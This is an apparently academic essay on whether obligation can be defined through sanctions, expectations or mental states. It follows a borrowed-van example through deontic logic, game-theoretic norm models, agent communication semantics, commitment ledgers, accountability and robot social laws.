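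If V is just something bad that happens to Ann, the definition isn't circular, but it gives the wrong result in some cases. Smiley reports in *Relative necessity* that Anderson originally defined an obligatory action as one whose omission *entails* the sanction. But Ben might sleep through the evening and never notice that the van was late, or notice and say nothing. If either is possible, lateness doesn't entail a sanction, so by this definition Ann had no obligation to be on time.

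The definition also implies obligations where there are none. Suppose a man points a gun at Ann and tells her to hand over Ben's van. If he is certain to shoot her unless she obeys, this reading makes it her obligation to give him the van. H. L. A. Hart used a gunman to attack the theory that laws are orders backed by threats. He argued that we might say the victim *was obliged* to hand over the money, but not that he *had an obligation* to. If Ann escaped in the van, nobody would think she had wronged the gunman.

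Replacing V with something good leads to the same problems. *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst, 2006) also discusses a definition on which A is obligatory if "the good thing" requires it. If the good thing is that everyone does what they ought to, the definition is again circular. If it is Ann's own safety, the definition still makes it obligatory for her to obey the gunman.

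Anderson did achieve a more limited reduction. He replaced obligation, permission and prohibition with the ordinary logic of necessity and one symbol that marks violations. This is useful to a programmer, who can derive all three concepts from that symbol, but the program still has to include it.

Some social scientists have also defined norms by sanctions. Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) objects that people often comply when nobody could catch them, as many players did in the experiments on promises. Punishing someone also usually leaves the punisher worse off, so this account has to explain why anyone does it. If people punish only because others would punish them for not doing so, the same question arises about those others.

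### A street with goals of its own

The computer scientists Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre took up Anderson's link between obligation and violation. They treat the source of the rules, such as a legal system, as if it were an agent with beliefs, desires and goals. Their paper *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality* compares this to the way people explain the behaviour of an affectionate cat or a stubborn screw. On this view, an obligation is something the imaginary agent wants a real agent to do.

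Boella and van der Torre give six conditions for an obligation in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*. To apply them to the van, suppose that Ann and Ben live in a street whose residents lend each other vehicles, and treat the street as the agent. The context Y is that Ann has promised and Ben hasn't released her. The required result x is that the van is back by six. V means that the street counts Ann as a violator, and the sanction s is that nobody lends her a vehicle for a year.

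| Rule | Whose desire or goal it is | In the van case |
|---|---|---|
| If Y, then x | The street's, assigned to Ann | It wants her to have the van back by six |
| If Y and not x, then V | The street's | If the van is late, it wants to count her as a violator |
| Not V | The street's | It would prefer that she violated nothing |
| If Y and V, then s | The street's | If it counts her as a violator, it wants to stop lending to her |
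| If Y, then not s | The street's | Otherwise it would rather go on lending to her |
| If Y, then not s | Ann's | She wants to go on borrowing |

Boella and van der Torre's definition handles the afternoon well. The first five rules describe only the street's attitudes, so the removal job doesn't change them, and Ann presumably still wants to be able to borrow things. If Ben releases her, Y becomes false and the obligation no longer applies. The definition also doesn't require an actual sanction. The street only has to *want* to detect and punish violations, so Ann can owe Ben the van even if nobody notices that it is late. *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) uses this to model agents that break a norm because they expect to go unpunished.

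The last rule is a problem because it implies that Ann has no obligation if she is moving abroad and doesn't care whether the street ever lends to her again. It also implies that a millionaire who doesn't mind fines has no obligation to obey parking rules. Boella and van der Torre include the rule because a norm would have no effect if its sanction bothered nobody. That is a good reason to choose sanctions people dislike, but it doesn't show that someone indifferent to a sanction has no obligation.

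The context also mentions a promise, and if promising means undertaking an obligation, as Owens holds, the definition is circular. Boella and van der Torre have an answer. They treat "this counts as that" rules as the system's beliefs. In their example, a fenced field counts as property, and nobody may trespass on property. They then show that a second set of rules, which forbids entering fenced fields and never mentions property, produces the same violations in the same situations. The word "promise" could be dispensable in the same way. The street could believe that saying "I'll have it back by six" counts as a promise, or it could attach its goals directly to those words.

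### Who may make the rules?

A protection racket fits the six conditions more naturally than a single gunman does. A gang wants money from every shopkeeper, treats non-payment as an offence and smashes the windows of those who don't pay. Both the gang and the shopkeepers would prefer that no windows were smashed. So under the six conditions, every shopkeeper has an obligation to pay.

Boella and van der Torre could reply that a normative system exists only because its members collectively accept it. But if acceptance means going along with the gang's demands, a frightened town accepts them. The 2006 paper quotes a stronger requirement from Rosaria Conte and colleagues, that people must see whoever issues a norm as *entitled* to issue it. This requirement excludes the gang, but it relies on entitlement, which is the kind of idea the definition was supposed to replace.

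Conte and colleagues also require that people not think the norm serves only its issuer's private interest. This requirement excludes an ordinary gang's demands without using the idea of entitlement, but it doesn't exclude those of a gang that robs shops to pay for a hospital. It also explains why the agent in the van example has to be the street. Ben wants his van back for his own purposes, so his wish alone would not count as a norm, but the street's practice of returning borrowed things benefits everyone who borrows or lends.

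The best reductive answer is in Boella and van der Torre's own account of acceptance. They say that agents accept a norm when they will act on it and doing so achieves what they want. The shopkeepers pay but get nothing they want in return, so they haven't accepted the norm. If the gang kept burglars away at a price the shopkeepers thought worth paying, its demand would count as an accepted norm, but a reductionist might fairly reply that the gang had become a small local government. A reductionist would find it harder to explain why a norm binds someone who gains nothing from it, such as a resident who lends her van every week and never borrows anything.

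In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos model obligations without an imaginary agent. Each obligation has a target, who must do something by a deadline, and a creditor, who prefers that it happen. In their example, a student wants to keep a library book for two weeks, but the library wants it back after one. They argue that the library's preference has no direct effect on the student, who returns the book to avoid a fine or, in other cases, because of social ties. But the model doesn't define obligations by preferences. It lists obligations separately and uses that list to work out what the creditor prefers. Ben also prefers that Ann bring him a coffee, and only the list shows that she isn't obliged to.

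They also consider a library that can't impose the fine itself. It obliges a finance department to fine late borrowers, and the only stable outcome is then that the student returns the book on time. The example is about designing rules, but it also shows that a threat of sanctions can depend on an obligation to punish.

Unlike designs that store obligations alongside desires and rank the two, Boella and van der Torre's design doesn't treat obligations as basic. But their program still has to list what the normative system is modeled as wanting from each agent and mark each violation. These entries are separate from the agent's own goals and serve as a record of obligations.

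### Conventions

Definitions based on expectations start from David Lewis's 1969 account of convention. Roughly, a regularity is a convention in a group when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do, all of which is common knowledge. The standard example is driving on the right, since people don't care much which side they drive on as long as everyone picks the same one. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, such a situation is a coordination game, and a convention is one of its equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate.

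Lewis's definition contains no hidden "ought", and only a prudential one follows from it. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, explains that drivers ought to keep to the right in the sense that they otherwise risk killing someone or being killed. A driver who wants to avoid that needs no further reason to keep right. Ann, however, gains by keeping the van while Ben relies on her to return it. Her obligation to him is therefore not a convention in Lewis's sense, even if convention determines which words count as a promise.

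### What others think one ought to do

Cristina Bicchieri's definition is meant for such cases, in which people could all gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to. It says that a rule R is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of this kind.
2. They prefer to follow R on condition that
   - they believe that enough others follow it (*empirical expectations*), and
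   - they believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps also prefer them to and may punish them if they don't (*normative expectations*).

A norm can exist even if some people don't meet the conditions. If Ann doesn't care about returning borrowed things but most of her neighbours do, the norm still applies to her. A norm can even exist when nobody can be seen following it. Bicchieri describes Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay. They avoided such offers because they knew the norm of reciprocity applied to them.

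Bicchieri also answers the objection that people follow norms too quickly to consult their beliefs and preferences. A belief can be a disposition that a person notices only when something challenges it. Someone who tells the truth automatically may discover, when asked, that they would stop if everyone else lied, which means their preference for honesty was already conditional.

### A norm inside a prisoner's dilemma

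Bicchieri turns the definition into a formula for how much a player values an outcome. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write it as:

U<sub>i</sub>(s) = π<sub>i</sub>(s) − k<sub>i</sub> max max {π<sub>m</sub>(N<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>−j</sub>), s<sub>−j</sub>) − π<sub>m</sub>(s), 0}

Here s is what everyone does, and π<sub>i</sub>(s) is player i's material payoff. N<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>−j</sub>) is the action the norm requires of the violator j, given what the others do. The expression in curly brackets is therefore the payoff that another player m loses because of j's violation. The second "max" picks the player who loses most, and the first handles cases where more than one player could count as the violator. The weight k<sub>i</sub> is player i's sensitivity to the norm.

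In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without a norm, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Under a norm of cooperating with someone who cooperates, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but reduces the other's payoff by 3, so the value to her is 5 − 3k. The formula also subtracts 3k when she is the victim, so cooperating with a defector has a value of −3k to her. If both defect, the norm doesn't apply.

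| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | −3k |
| She defects | 5 − 3k | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, she prefers to cooperate when 3 > 5 − 3k, which means that k must be above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 she is indifferent. This agrees with Bicchieri's general condition that k must exceed the gain from defecting divided by the other player's loss, here (5 − 3)/(3 − 0). If both players have a k above 2/3, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria.

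Which of the two happens depends on what the players expect. If k is 1, cooperating gives her 3 if the other player cooperates and −3 if the other defects, while defecting gives her 2 and 1 respectively. She should then cooperate only if she thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the other player will. Doubling k lowers this threshold to about 64%, but it never falls below 50%, however much she cares about the norm.

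Ann doesn't face this uncertainty, because Ben has already cooperated by lending her the van. Suppose that keeping it is worth 5 to her and returning it is worth 3, and that Ben gets 3 if it comes back on time and 0 if it doesn't. If her k is 0.5, keeping the van is worth 3.5 to her, so she keeps it. Under N, she should still return it, whatever her k is. The formula keeps what the norm requires (N) separate from how much she cares (k), and only k is a fact about her preferences. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) measured individual players' sensitivity to norms and related it to how they played several games. Such a measurement is evidence about k but doesn't show where N comes from.

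The formula also gives no penalty for harmless violations. If Ben is away and doesn't need his van, Ann's lateness doesn't harm him, so nothing is subtracted from her payoff. A later version by Bicchieri and Sontuoso subtracts a fixed amount for breaking a rule, even when nobody is harmed. This fits promises better, but the modeller again has to specify the rule.

### The "ought" inside the belief

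Bicchieri describes N as a function that takes what a player expects others to do and returns what she "ought to do". The formula therefore uses an "ought" as its input and calculates how people respond to it. This is common in economics. For example, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe a family of models in which people trade off what they want to do against what they ought to do according to shared norms.

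The second condition in the definition of a social norm raises the same problem. Bicchieri writes that my belief that others expect me to conform may be merely empirical (they predict I will because I always have), or it may be a belief that they think I have an *obligation* to conform. The first reading avoids "ought", but the expectation is then only a prediction, like Ben's expectation of a coffee. The definition uses the concept of obligation if we take the second reading, as Bicchieri and Sontuoso do when they define normative expectations as beliefs about what others believe one ought to do.

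A reductionist might answer that this isn't circular, because Bicchieri can explain a norm by what people believe about obligations, whether or not anyone really has one. A historian can likewise define a witch-hunt by what people believed about witches without believing in witches. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of behaviour, but it doesn't work for a definition of obligation. If obligations are like witches, which didn't exist, then Ann only thinks she owes Ben something, and the theory has eliminated obligations instead of reducing them.

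Someone who wants a true reduction has to explain the "ought" in the belief without using another "ought". Replacing "they think I ought to" with "they will punish me if I don't" would make the gunman's demand count as an obligation. A more promising reply is that thinking someone ought to do something is a practical attitude rather than a belief about a special kind of fact. The attitude is a set of tendencies to demand the action, to get angry with anyone who fails to do it, and to feel guilty about failing oneself. The tendency to feel guilty helps distinguish this attitude from the gunman's, since he may be furious with Ann for escaping but doesn't hold himself to any similar rule. It is an open question whether anyone can fully describe guilt and this kind of anger without the thought that somebody has done wrong.

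Bicchieri's definition also leaves out part of what Ann may owe. Under it, a social norm binds people only while they expect enough others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. Once people stop expecting honesty, they stop being honest, and the norm probably disappears. But if Ann promised Ben the van before the thieves arrived, their arrival doesn't seem to release her from the promise. Bicchieri separates social norms from moral rules, which need not depend on what others do, so this omission limits the theory's scope but isn't a mistake.

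### Norms without a reduction

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood (2013) don't try to remove the "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if:

1. a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that support it, such as judging that people should follow it;
2. a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have such attitudes.

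This is a partial reduction, since it explains a group's norm by the attitudes of individuals and what they know about one another. But those attitudes are themselves normative, and Brennan and colleagues don't define them in terms of anything else. A shared desire isn't enough, because everyone in the street might want Ann to paint her house, and know that the others want it too, without thinking that she has to.

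According to Brennan and colleagues, norms differ from other social practices in making people accountable to one another. Valentini describes norms similarly in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*. When someone jumps a queue in Britain, the others have the standing to complain. Accountability also explains why the gunman and the racket create no norms. The shopkeepers all know that paying is wise, but they don't think that a shopkeeper who gets away without paying has done anything wrong.

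The two theories disagree about whether a social norm can exist when hardly anyone believes in it. In one of Bicchieri's examples, most women in a community dislike wearing a veil and don't think that anyone ought to, but each believes that the others do think so. They all wear it, and each takes the others' veils as evidence of sincere conviction. This is a social norm by Bicchieri's definition, but if the men don't believe in it either, it isn't one by Brennan and colleagues' definition, because hardly anyone has the required attitude. Bicchieri's definition is more useful for predicting what the women will wear, while Brennan and colleagues' is better for deciding whether anyone would sincerely hold a woman to account for not wearing a veil.

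Neither definition fits a promise between two people very well. If Ann lives on a street with a hundred residents and stops believing that people should return what they borrow, the norm loses little support. If she and Ben were alone on an island, it would lose half. It is unclear whether the remaining half would be a "significant proportion", but Ann would have made the same promise in both places.

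## Should commitments be public records rather than private states of mind?

It helps if both parties to a promise can later point to what was said, even if nobody else heard it. Designers of software agents faced this problem in the 1990s, when they wanted programs built by different companies to trade and cooperate by exchanging messages. They could define a message such as "agree" by the sender's state of mind or by what the sender now owes.

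### Messages as reports on the sender's mind

The two best-known languages for such messages were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the standard published by FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. In both, a message has a type, such as "inform" or "request", and content. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts* (1996), Smith and Cohen complained that KQML had no precise semantics, so designers could not be certain that they understood a message type in the same way. Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin proposed a semantics describing how messages affect the participants' beliefs and intentions. FIPA also defined its messages by beliefs and intentions, and critics call this approach mentalistic.

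FIPA (2002) sets three conditions for an agent i to inform an agent j of φ:

- i believes φ;
- i intends j to come to believe φ;
- i does not already believe that j has a view about φ.

The standard writes the first and third conditions as a precondition, and what i hopes to achieve as an effect:

Precondition: B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ)

Effect: B<sub>j</sub>φ

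Here B<sub>i</sub>φ means that i believes φ. Bif<sub>j</sub>φ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif<sub>j</sub>φ means that j thinks one of them likely. So if Ann's program informs Ben's that the van has a full tank, Ann's program must believe this and must not think that Ben's already has an opinion about it. Whether Ben's program believes the message depends on how much it trusts Ann's.

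The FIPA standard defines "agree", which looks like a promise, as a kind of "inform" in which the sender reports that it intends to do something once a stated condition holds. Suppose Ann's program agrees at noon to return the van by six, and intends to. If it drops the intention at half past three, the message was still correct, because the program did have that intention at noon. Ben's program can send "cancel" to report that it no longer intends Ann's to return the van, but the definition of "cancel" does not include releasing Ann from any obligation. FIPA recommends the same message for ending a subscription, and concedes in a footnote that its formal model might not properly capture what that involves.

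Smith and Cohen define messages by joint intentions. When an agent makes a request, it openly takes on a persistent goal that the other agent do the action, along with a team member's usual duty to report if the goal lapses. The other agent can refuse, which frees the requester, or confirm and take on a matching goal. Smith and Cohen prove that a request followed by a confirmation produces a joint persistent goal.

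In *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, Smith, Cohen and colleagues treat an inform as an attempt with an ideal result and a minimum one. Ideally, the agents come to mutually believe the statement. At a minimum, they must mutually believe that the sender believes it, and the sender must try again if this fails. If the receiver understands but remains unconvinced, the sender may stop.

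Smith and colleagues point out that under FIPA's definition of a request, nothing requires a sender who changes its mind to tell the receiver. They illustrate the problem with an offer in which an agent says only that it will do something for as long as it believes the other agent wants it. If that belief changes, the agent can drop the plan without telling the other. It doesn't have to report success either. They propose a standing offer instead, which commits both agents once the receiver accepts.

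The joint-intention version therefore adds a duty to notify, which FIPA's version lacks. But the joint-intention proofs assume that agents are sincere, so they do not apply if Ann's program never intended to return the van.

### Who can check?

Suppose Ben's company suspects that Ann's program reported a full tank without believing it. The fuel gauge can show that the report was false, but not what the program believed. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that mentalistic definitions therefore cannot serve as requirements in an open system, where independent companies contribute programs that serve different interests. The companies cannot inspect each other's code. Even if they could, Singh argues, existing theories would not let them work out a unique set of beliefs and intentions from it.

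Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, agrees that nobody understood how to attribute FIPA-like mental states to programs, but offers a way to keep one mental concept, knowledge. Wooldridge defines a program as knowing φ if φ is true in every situation where the program could have its present internal state. If a program's memory contains "tank full" only when the tank is full, the program knows that the tank is full whenever it has that entry. Someone with the code can try to prove that the program informs others only of what it knows.

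Wooldridge also defines a "commit" message, which a program may send only if it knows that it will perform the action in time. This is stricter than an ordinary promise. Ann's program could not correctly commit to six o'clock if, given its information, it might still take a better-paid job. The definition makes mental states checkable for someone who has the code, but Ben's company would still need Ann's company to share it.

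Singh also argues from human examples. A person who raises a hand at an auction makes a bid, whatever she intended, and a shopper who presses "submit" authorises a charge. But Singh concedes that observers may have to infer intentions to tell whether somebody was signalling or just exercising his arm. Ben may likewise have to judge whether Ann was promising or joking. Programs don't have this problem because every message carries a label for its type, so the case for ignoring private intentions is stronger for programs than for people.

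In lecture slides for a course on *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) later called compliance "impossible under mentalism" and noted that the AI approach to messaging had not spread widely. "Impossible" is too strong if someone has the code and uses a definition like Wooldridge's. The low uptake doesn't show that the semantics was to blame, since standards fail for many reasons.

### The van in a ledger

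Singh proposes defining messages by the social commitments they create or change. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999), a commitment has four parts:

C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to see that p comes true. G is the group whose rules apply to them and that settles their disputes. In the van case, x is Ann, y is Ben, G is their street, and p is "the van is back by six". Singh's later work on trust splits p into a condition (here, that Ben hands over the van) and a content (that Ann returns it by six).

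Singh allows six operations on a commitment:

- **Create** adds it, for example when the debtor makes a promise or takes on a role.
- **Discharge** satisfies it, and happens automatically when p comes true.
- **Cancel** lets the debtor revoke it, as far as the group's rules allow.
- **Release** lets the debtor off, and only the creditor or the group can do this.
- **Delegate** replaces the debtor, by an act of the new debtor or the group.
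- **Assign** replaces the creditor, by an act of the present creditor, if authorised, or the group.

The table applies them to the van. The rows after half past three are alternatives.

| Event | What Ann wants | Operation | The record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning: Ann promises and takes the van | To return it by six | Create | Ann owes Ben the van by six |
| Half past three: Ann decides to take the removal job | To keep it until nine | None | Ann owes Ben the van by six |
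| Ben writes, "keep it till Monday" | To keep it until nine | Release | Nothing is due at six |
| Ann's brother takes over responsibility for its return | To keep it until nine | Delegate | Her brother owes Ben the van by six |
| Ben transfers his claim to his sister | To keep it until nine | Assign | Ann owes Ben's sister the van by six |
| Ann withdraws under a street rule that charges a day's hire | To keep it until nine | Cancel | Ann owes Ben a day's hire |
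| Ann turns the job down and drives back in time | To return it by six | Discharge | Nothing is due |
| Six o'clock passes without the van | To keep it until nine | None | The van is overdue |

The record stays the same when Ann changes her goal, because changing a goal is not one of the six operations. Anyone who sees the messages and can tell whether the van is back can keep the record, without knowing what Ann believes. Beliefs matter only if the commitment mentions them. For example, Singh distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from one to make it *appear* green to the creditor.

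An obligation persists because of the group's rules about who may change the record, not because of the record alone. A group could forbid all cancellations or let debtors cancel whenever they like. Under the second policy, Ann could end her commitment by announcing that she had changed her mind, and her promise would be worth little more than a FIPA report of her intention. Singh treats many of these rules as commitments about commitments, which he calls metacommitments.

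The rules also need to cover cases that the operations handle badly. For example, delegation does not require the creditor's consent, so Ben might lose a reliable debtor when Ann's brother takes over. The last row goes slightly beyond the 1999 definition, which leaves out time for simplicity and has no operation for missing a deadline. But Singh says that a metacommitment may prescribe a substitute for a broken commitment, and a designer could use this to make Ann owe an apology or a share of her fee.

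### A commitment without mutual belief

Singh objects to Levesque and colleagues' attempt to build commitments out of mutual beliefs. If messages can get lost, Ann cannot be sure that Ben received hers until he acknowledges it, and he cannot be sure that his acknowledgement arrived until she acknowledges that. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one cannot be sure it arrived. Theories that assume one message is enough avoid this difficulty only by idealising communication.

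A second argument is based on a hypothetical letter in which Singh offers a student a research assistantship. In Singh's view, the commitment begins when the letter is posted, although the two can't have mutual beliefs about the offer until she has read it. If the letter gets lost, Singh avoids being held to the commitment only because nobody else knows about it, and anyone who found the letter could prove that the commitment existed.

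This is a good counterexample to defining a commitment by what the two parties mutually believe, but a weaker one to a definition that uses the attitudes of a wider group. A reductionist could say that the university is disposed to hold Singh to the letter if somebody produces it, much as Boella and van der Torre's imaginary street can want to count Ann as a violator before anyone notices that the van is late.

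Singh treats commitment as a primitive and uses it to define several related ideas. A right is a commitment seen from the creditor's side, and what someone ought to do is a commitment to the group that she cannot cancel. A custom is an unstated commitment that every member has to the group, such as "always responding to whoever communicates with you". Traum and Allen gave each agent its own rule about responding, whereas Singh makes responding a commitment to the community, which better explains why the stranger can complain if Ann ignores him. But Singh's account, like Anderson's violation symbol, still relies on one normative idea to define the others.

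The new definitions of messages follow the same pattern. In Singh's social semantics, an agent that informs another commits itself to the statement being true, to believing it, and to having grounds for it. A lie breaks the commitment to believing the statement, but the message still counts as an inform, and the receiver can hold the sender to the statement's truth. So Ben's program has a valid complaint about the empty tank without having to show what Ann's program believed.

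Requests fit this account less neatly. Singh's table of definitions gives the *receiver* a commitment to do what the sender asks. Taken literally, this would let a stranger commit Ann to handing over her van just by asking for it. Under the accompanying explanation, which is more sensible, the receiver is committed only if she accepts the request or some standing rule already requires her to do what he asks. Traum and Allen's rule avoids the problem because a request obliges the hearer only to accept or reject it.

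### Keeping score in an argument

Philosophers had already used public records to study arguments. In 1970, Charles Hamblin proposed giving each participant in a debate a *commitment store*, which lists the statements she has made or conceded. She need not believe them, but others can hold her to them. Robert Brandom later described conversation as a game in which participants keep score of what each is committed and entitled to.

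Kibble's *Dialectical text planning* adapts these ideas to programs. Each agent keeps a score of everyone's commitments, including its own. Commitments can be *practical* (to do something) or *propositional* (to justify a claim). In Kibble's example, one speaker tells another to take an umbrella. The hearer asks why, objects that it is sunny, and asks who predicted rain. On learning that it was a BBC weather forecaster, the hearer says "OK". The hearer is now committed to three claims (about the forecaster, the forecast and the rain) and to taking the umbrella. The speaker can hold the hearer to all four commitments without knowing whether the hearer was convinced.

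Each agent keeps its own record of commitments, so two records may differ. If Ben says "six" and Ann hears "nine", their records will describe different agreements, though each is internally consistent. Even a public commitment therefore needs shared evidence, such as a message log, or an authority like Singh's context group that can decide between the two versions.

Scorekeeping is also better suited to claims than to promises. In Kibble's system, a speaker can answer a challenge by retracting her claim, which is a sensible way to end an argument. If Ann could retract her promise as freely, Ben would not be entitled to the van. Kibble (*Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies*, 2007) notes that Brandom proposes sanctions for failing to fulfil a commitment but apparently none for arbitrarily withdrawing it. To handle promises, scorekeeping needs Singh's distinction between cancelling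 and releasing a commitment.

### Why would a debtor pay?

Ann's program could read in the record that it owes Ben the van at six and still take the removal job. Singh separates what commitments are from how agents use them and leaves their connection with rational choice for later work. A defender of the explanatory claim can therefore accept that commitments are public records and still say that Ann's beliefs and goals explain what she does.

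Kibble suggests two penalties to give selfish programs a reason to comply. An agent can refuse messages from an offender for a fixed time or until the offender justifies itself, and it can warn agents it trusts. Exclusion from a marketplace could cost a program's owner money, which matters because programs presumably feel no shame. These penalties explain compliance in terms of ordinary goals, but the agents imposing them need a record of who owed what. Those agents must also be willing to punish, and Kibble makes this willingness part of the definition of an agent that follows norms.

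Kibble also distinguishes explaining an action from justifying it. A bank robber who says he robs banks because "that's where the money is" explains his choice of target without justifying the robbery. If he says the banks destroyed his livelihood by foreclosing on the family farm, he at least appeals to a norm. Similarly, "the job paid more" explains why Ann kept the van but gives Ben no reason to excuse her.

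In *The Roles of Roles in Agent Communication Languages*, Boella, Damiano and colleagues tried to keep beliefs and goals in the meaning of messages while making them public. They give each agent a separate role in every conversation, and the role's beliefs and goals can differ from the agent's own. If Ann's program tells Ben's that the van is on its way, the sender's role believes this, even if the program itself knows that the van is across town. Designers can then apply FIPA's definitions to the role, and observers can work out the role's beliefs from the messages.

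In *A Synthesis Between Mental Attitudes and Social Commitments in Agent Communication Languages*, Boella, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2005) expect an agent to act as if it had its role's attitudes, and to keep those attitudes coherent. If Ann's program later says that the van never left, the program has to withdraw its earlier statement or contradict itself in public.

This solves much of the checking problem, but it doesn't actually reduce obligation to belief and intention. Boella and colleagues say roles preserve the normative character of the social approach, so Ann's program is still obliged to play its role properly. They would also need a rule about when a role may drop a goal. Without one, Ann's program could publicly give up its role's goal of returning the van, and the obligation would again end without Ben's consent.

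### Answering for a failure

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, consider norms and commitments important for accountability but insufficient. Drawing on research into public administration, they describe what should happen after a failure. An agent first gives an account of its conduct and answers questions about it. The agent that asked for the account then judges that conduct, and may impose a sanction or require a remedy, such as compensation or a new rule.

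They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A robot delivering supplies gives way to a rescue robot, runs into an obstacle that isn't on its map, and arrives hours late, after the condition of the wounded has worsened. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allowed this only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and orders the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. When several drones later break down, a supervisor holds the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

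A ledger could show that the delivery was late, but not that the robot had followed its rules or that one of those rules was the problem. To find this out, the operator needed to know what the robot had believed and why it chose its route. An agent's private reasoning therefore matters in deciding whether to excuse a failure, even if it has no bearing on what the agent owed.

Cranefield and Oren credit Matteo Baldoni and colleagues with a practical method for the first phase, built on an existing agent platform. Agreements between agents record who must account to whom for a task, and when the other party may ask for that account. Agents then combine reports on smaller tasks into an account of the whole. But the method relies on agents being fairly similar and sharing a view of the task, and on a single report of events being sufficient. Agents from competing companies may disagree about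 the rules as well as the events, so they also need a way to argue.

Much of this is still a research programme. Cranefield and Oren ask, for instance, how an agent can plead bad luck without making it an excuse for every failure. They also ask when an inquiry is worthwhile. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 31, the passenger may let it go, unless the extra minute made her miss an expensive flight.

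An agent that may have to explain itself must also store what it knew and which options it considered, but nobody has settled how much it must store. Suppose Ben's program asks at seven why the van is late, and Ann's program replies that the engine failed. The earlier messages prove that Ann owed Ben the van by six, but they can't show whether the excuse is true. To check it, Ben's program would need a repair bill or a log that Ann's program could not have altered. Without either, it would again have to guess what another company's program believed.

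## How does an agent with explicit obligations decide what to do?

Ann's program can store the entry "van due at Ben's by six" and still take the removal job, so its designers have to decide how stored obligations affect its choices. They could avoid the problem by building a program that cannot break a promise.

### Laws that nobody can break

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) took this approach with mobile robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. A project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about a hundred robots, programmed individually by members of the department. The robots could collide, block corridors or carry off things that others needed. A central controller could settle each conflict, or the robots could negotiate whenever two met, but so many robots might create too many conflicts to handle. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that the programmers agree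 on rules in advance, such as keeping to the right, and write only programs that obey them. Each programmer gives up some freedom but can rely on the other robots to follow the rules.

They proved that this works on an idealised grid of squares. Under their first traffic law, every robot follows the same snaking route through all the squares. No two robots collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100, a robot heading for the square just behind it needs 9,999 moves. Their second law, for robots that can see neighbouring squares, adds a network of one-way streets and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. This law also prevents collisions and lets robots plan routes close to the best possible.

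Designing such laws automatically is harder. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, found that it remains NP-complete even when laws can depend on much richer conditions, such as what a group of agents could bring about.

A robot can keep right without an entry marked "obligation", because its route planner may never consider the left side of the path. For this kind of traffic, the engineering claim that a working system needs no separate record of obligations is correct. Borrowing the van involves less predictable situations. A program that could never accept a job overrunning the loan would turn down the removal job, but it would also refuse to drive an injured neighbour to hospital if the trip would make the van late. If the engine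 failed at five, the program would break a law that its designers had assumed nobody could break, and it might have no rule for what to do next.

### Rules the agent can read

*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) gives two reasons against hard-wiring norms: changing circumstances can make a norm obsolete, and agents may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms. If Ann's street starts requiring borrowers to return vehicles with a full tank, a program that reads its norms from a list needs only a new entry. These are good reasons for storing norms as data, but they apply equally to tax rates and opening hours, so they don't show that norms are a special kind of data.

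Dignum and colleagues also argue against using stored norms only as a filter that removes every forbidden goal. An agent with such a filter would obey whenever it could, and they want obedience to be a decision. In their example, an academic is supposed to attend the weekly seminar but has an obligation to make a telephone call at the same time, and a filter would give her no way to choose between them.

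Traum and Allen take from Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi three ways in which an agent can get from an obligation to an action:

- It performs the obligatory action automatically.
- It adopts every obligation as a goal.
- It adopts an obligation as a goal only if the action would bring about something it wants.

On the first route, Ann's program drives the van back without considering the job. On the second, it has two goals, returning the van and earning more, and needs some way to choose between them. On the third, it returns the van only if doing so serves Ann, perhaps because she wants to borrow it again.

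A single agent can comply with norms in more than one way. *Cognitive dynamics of norm compliance. From norm adoption to flexible automated conformity* (Andrighetto and Conte, 2012) describes EMIL-A, an architecture in which an agent first comes to believe that a norm exists, may then adopt it as a goal for any of several reasons, and then acts on that goal. The agent can also come to comply automatically. Such an agent could answer questions as promptly as people do and still believe that it ought to answer.

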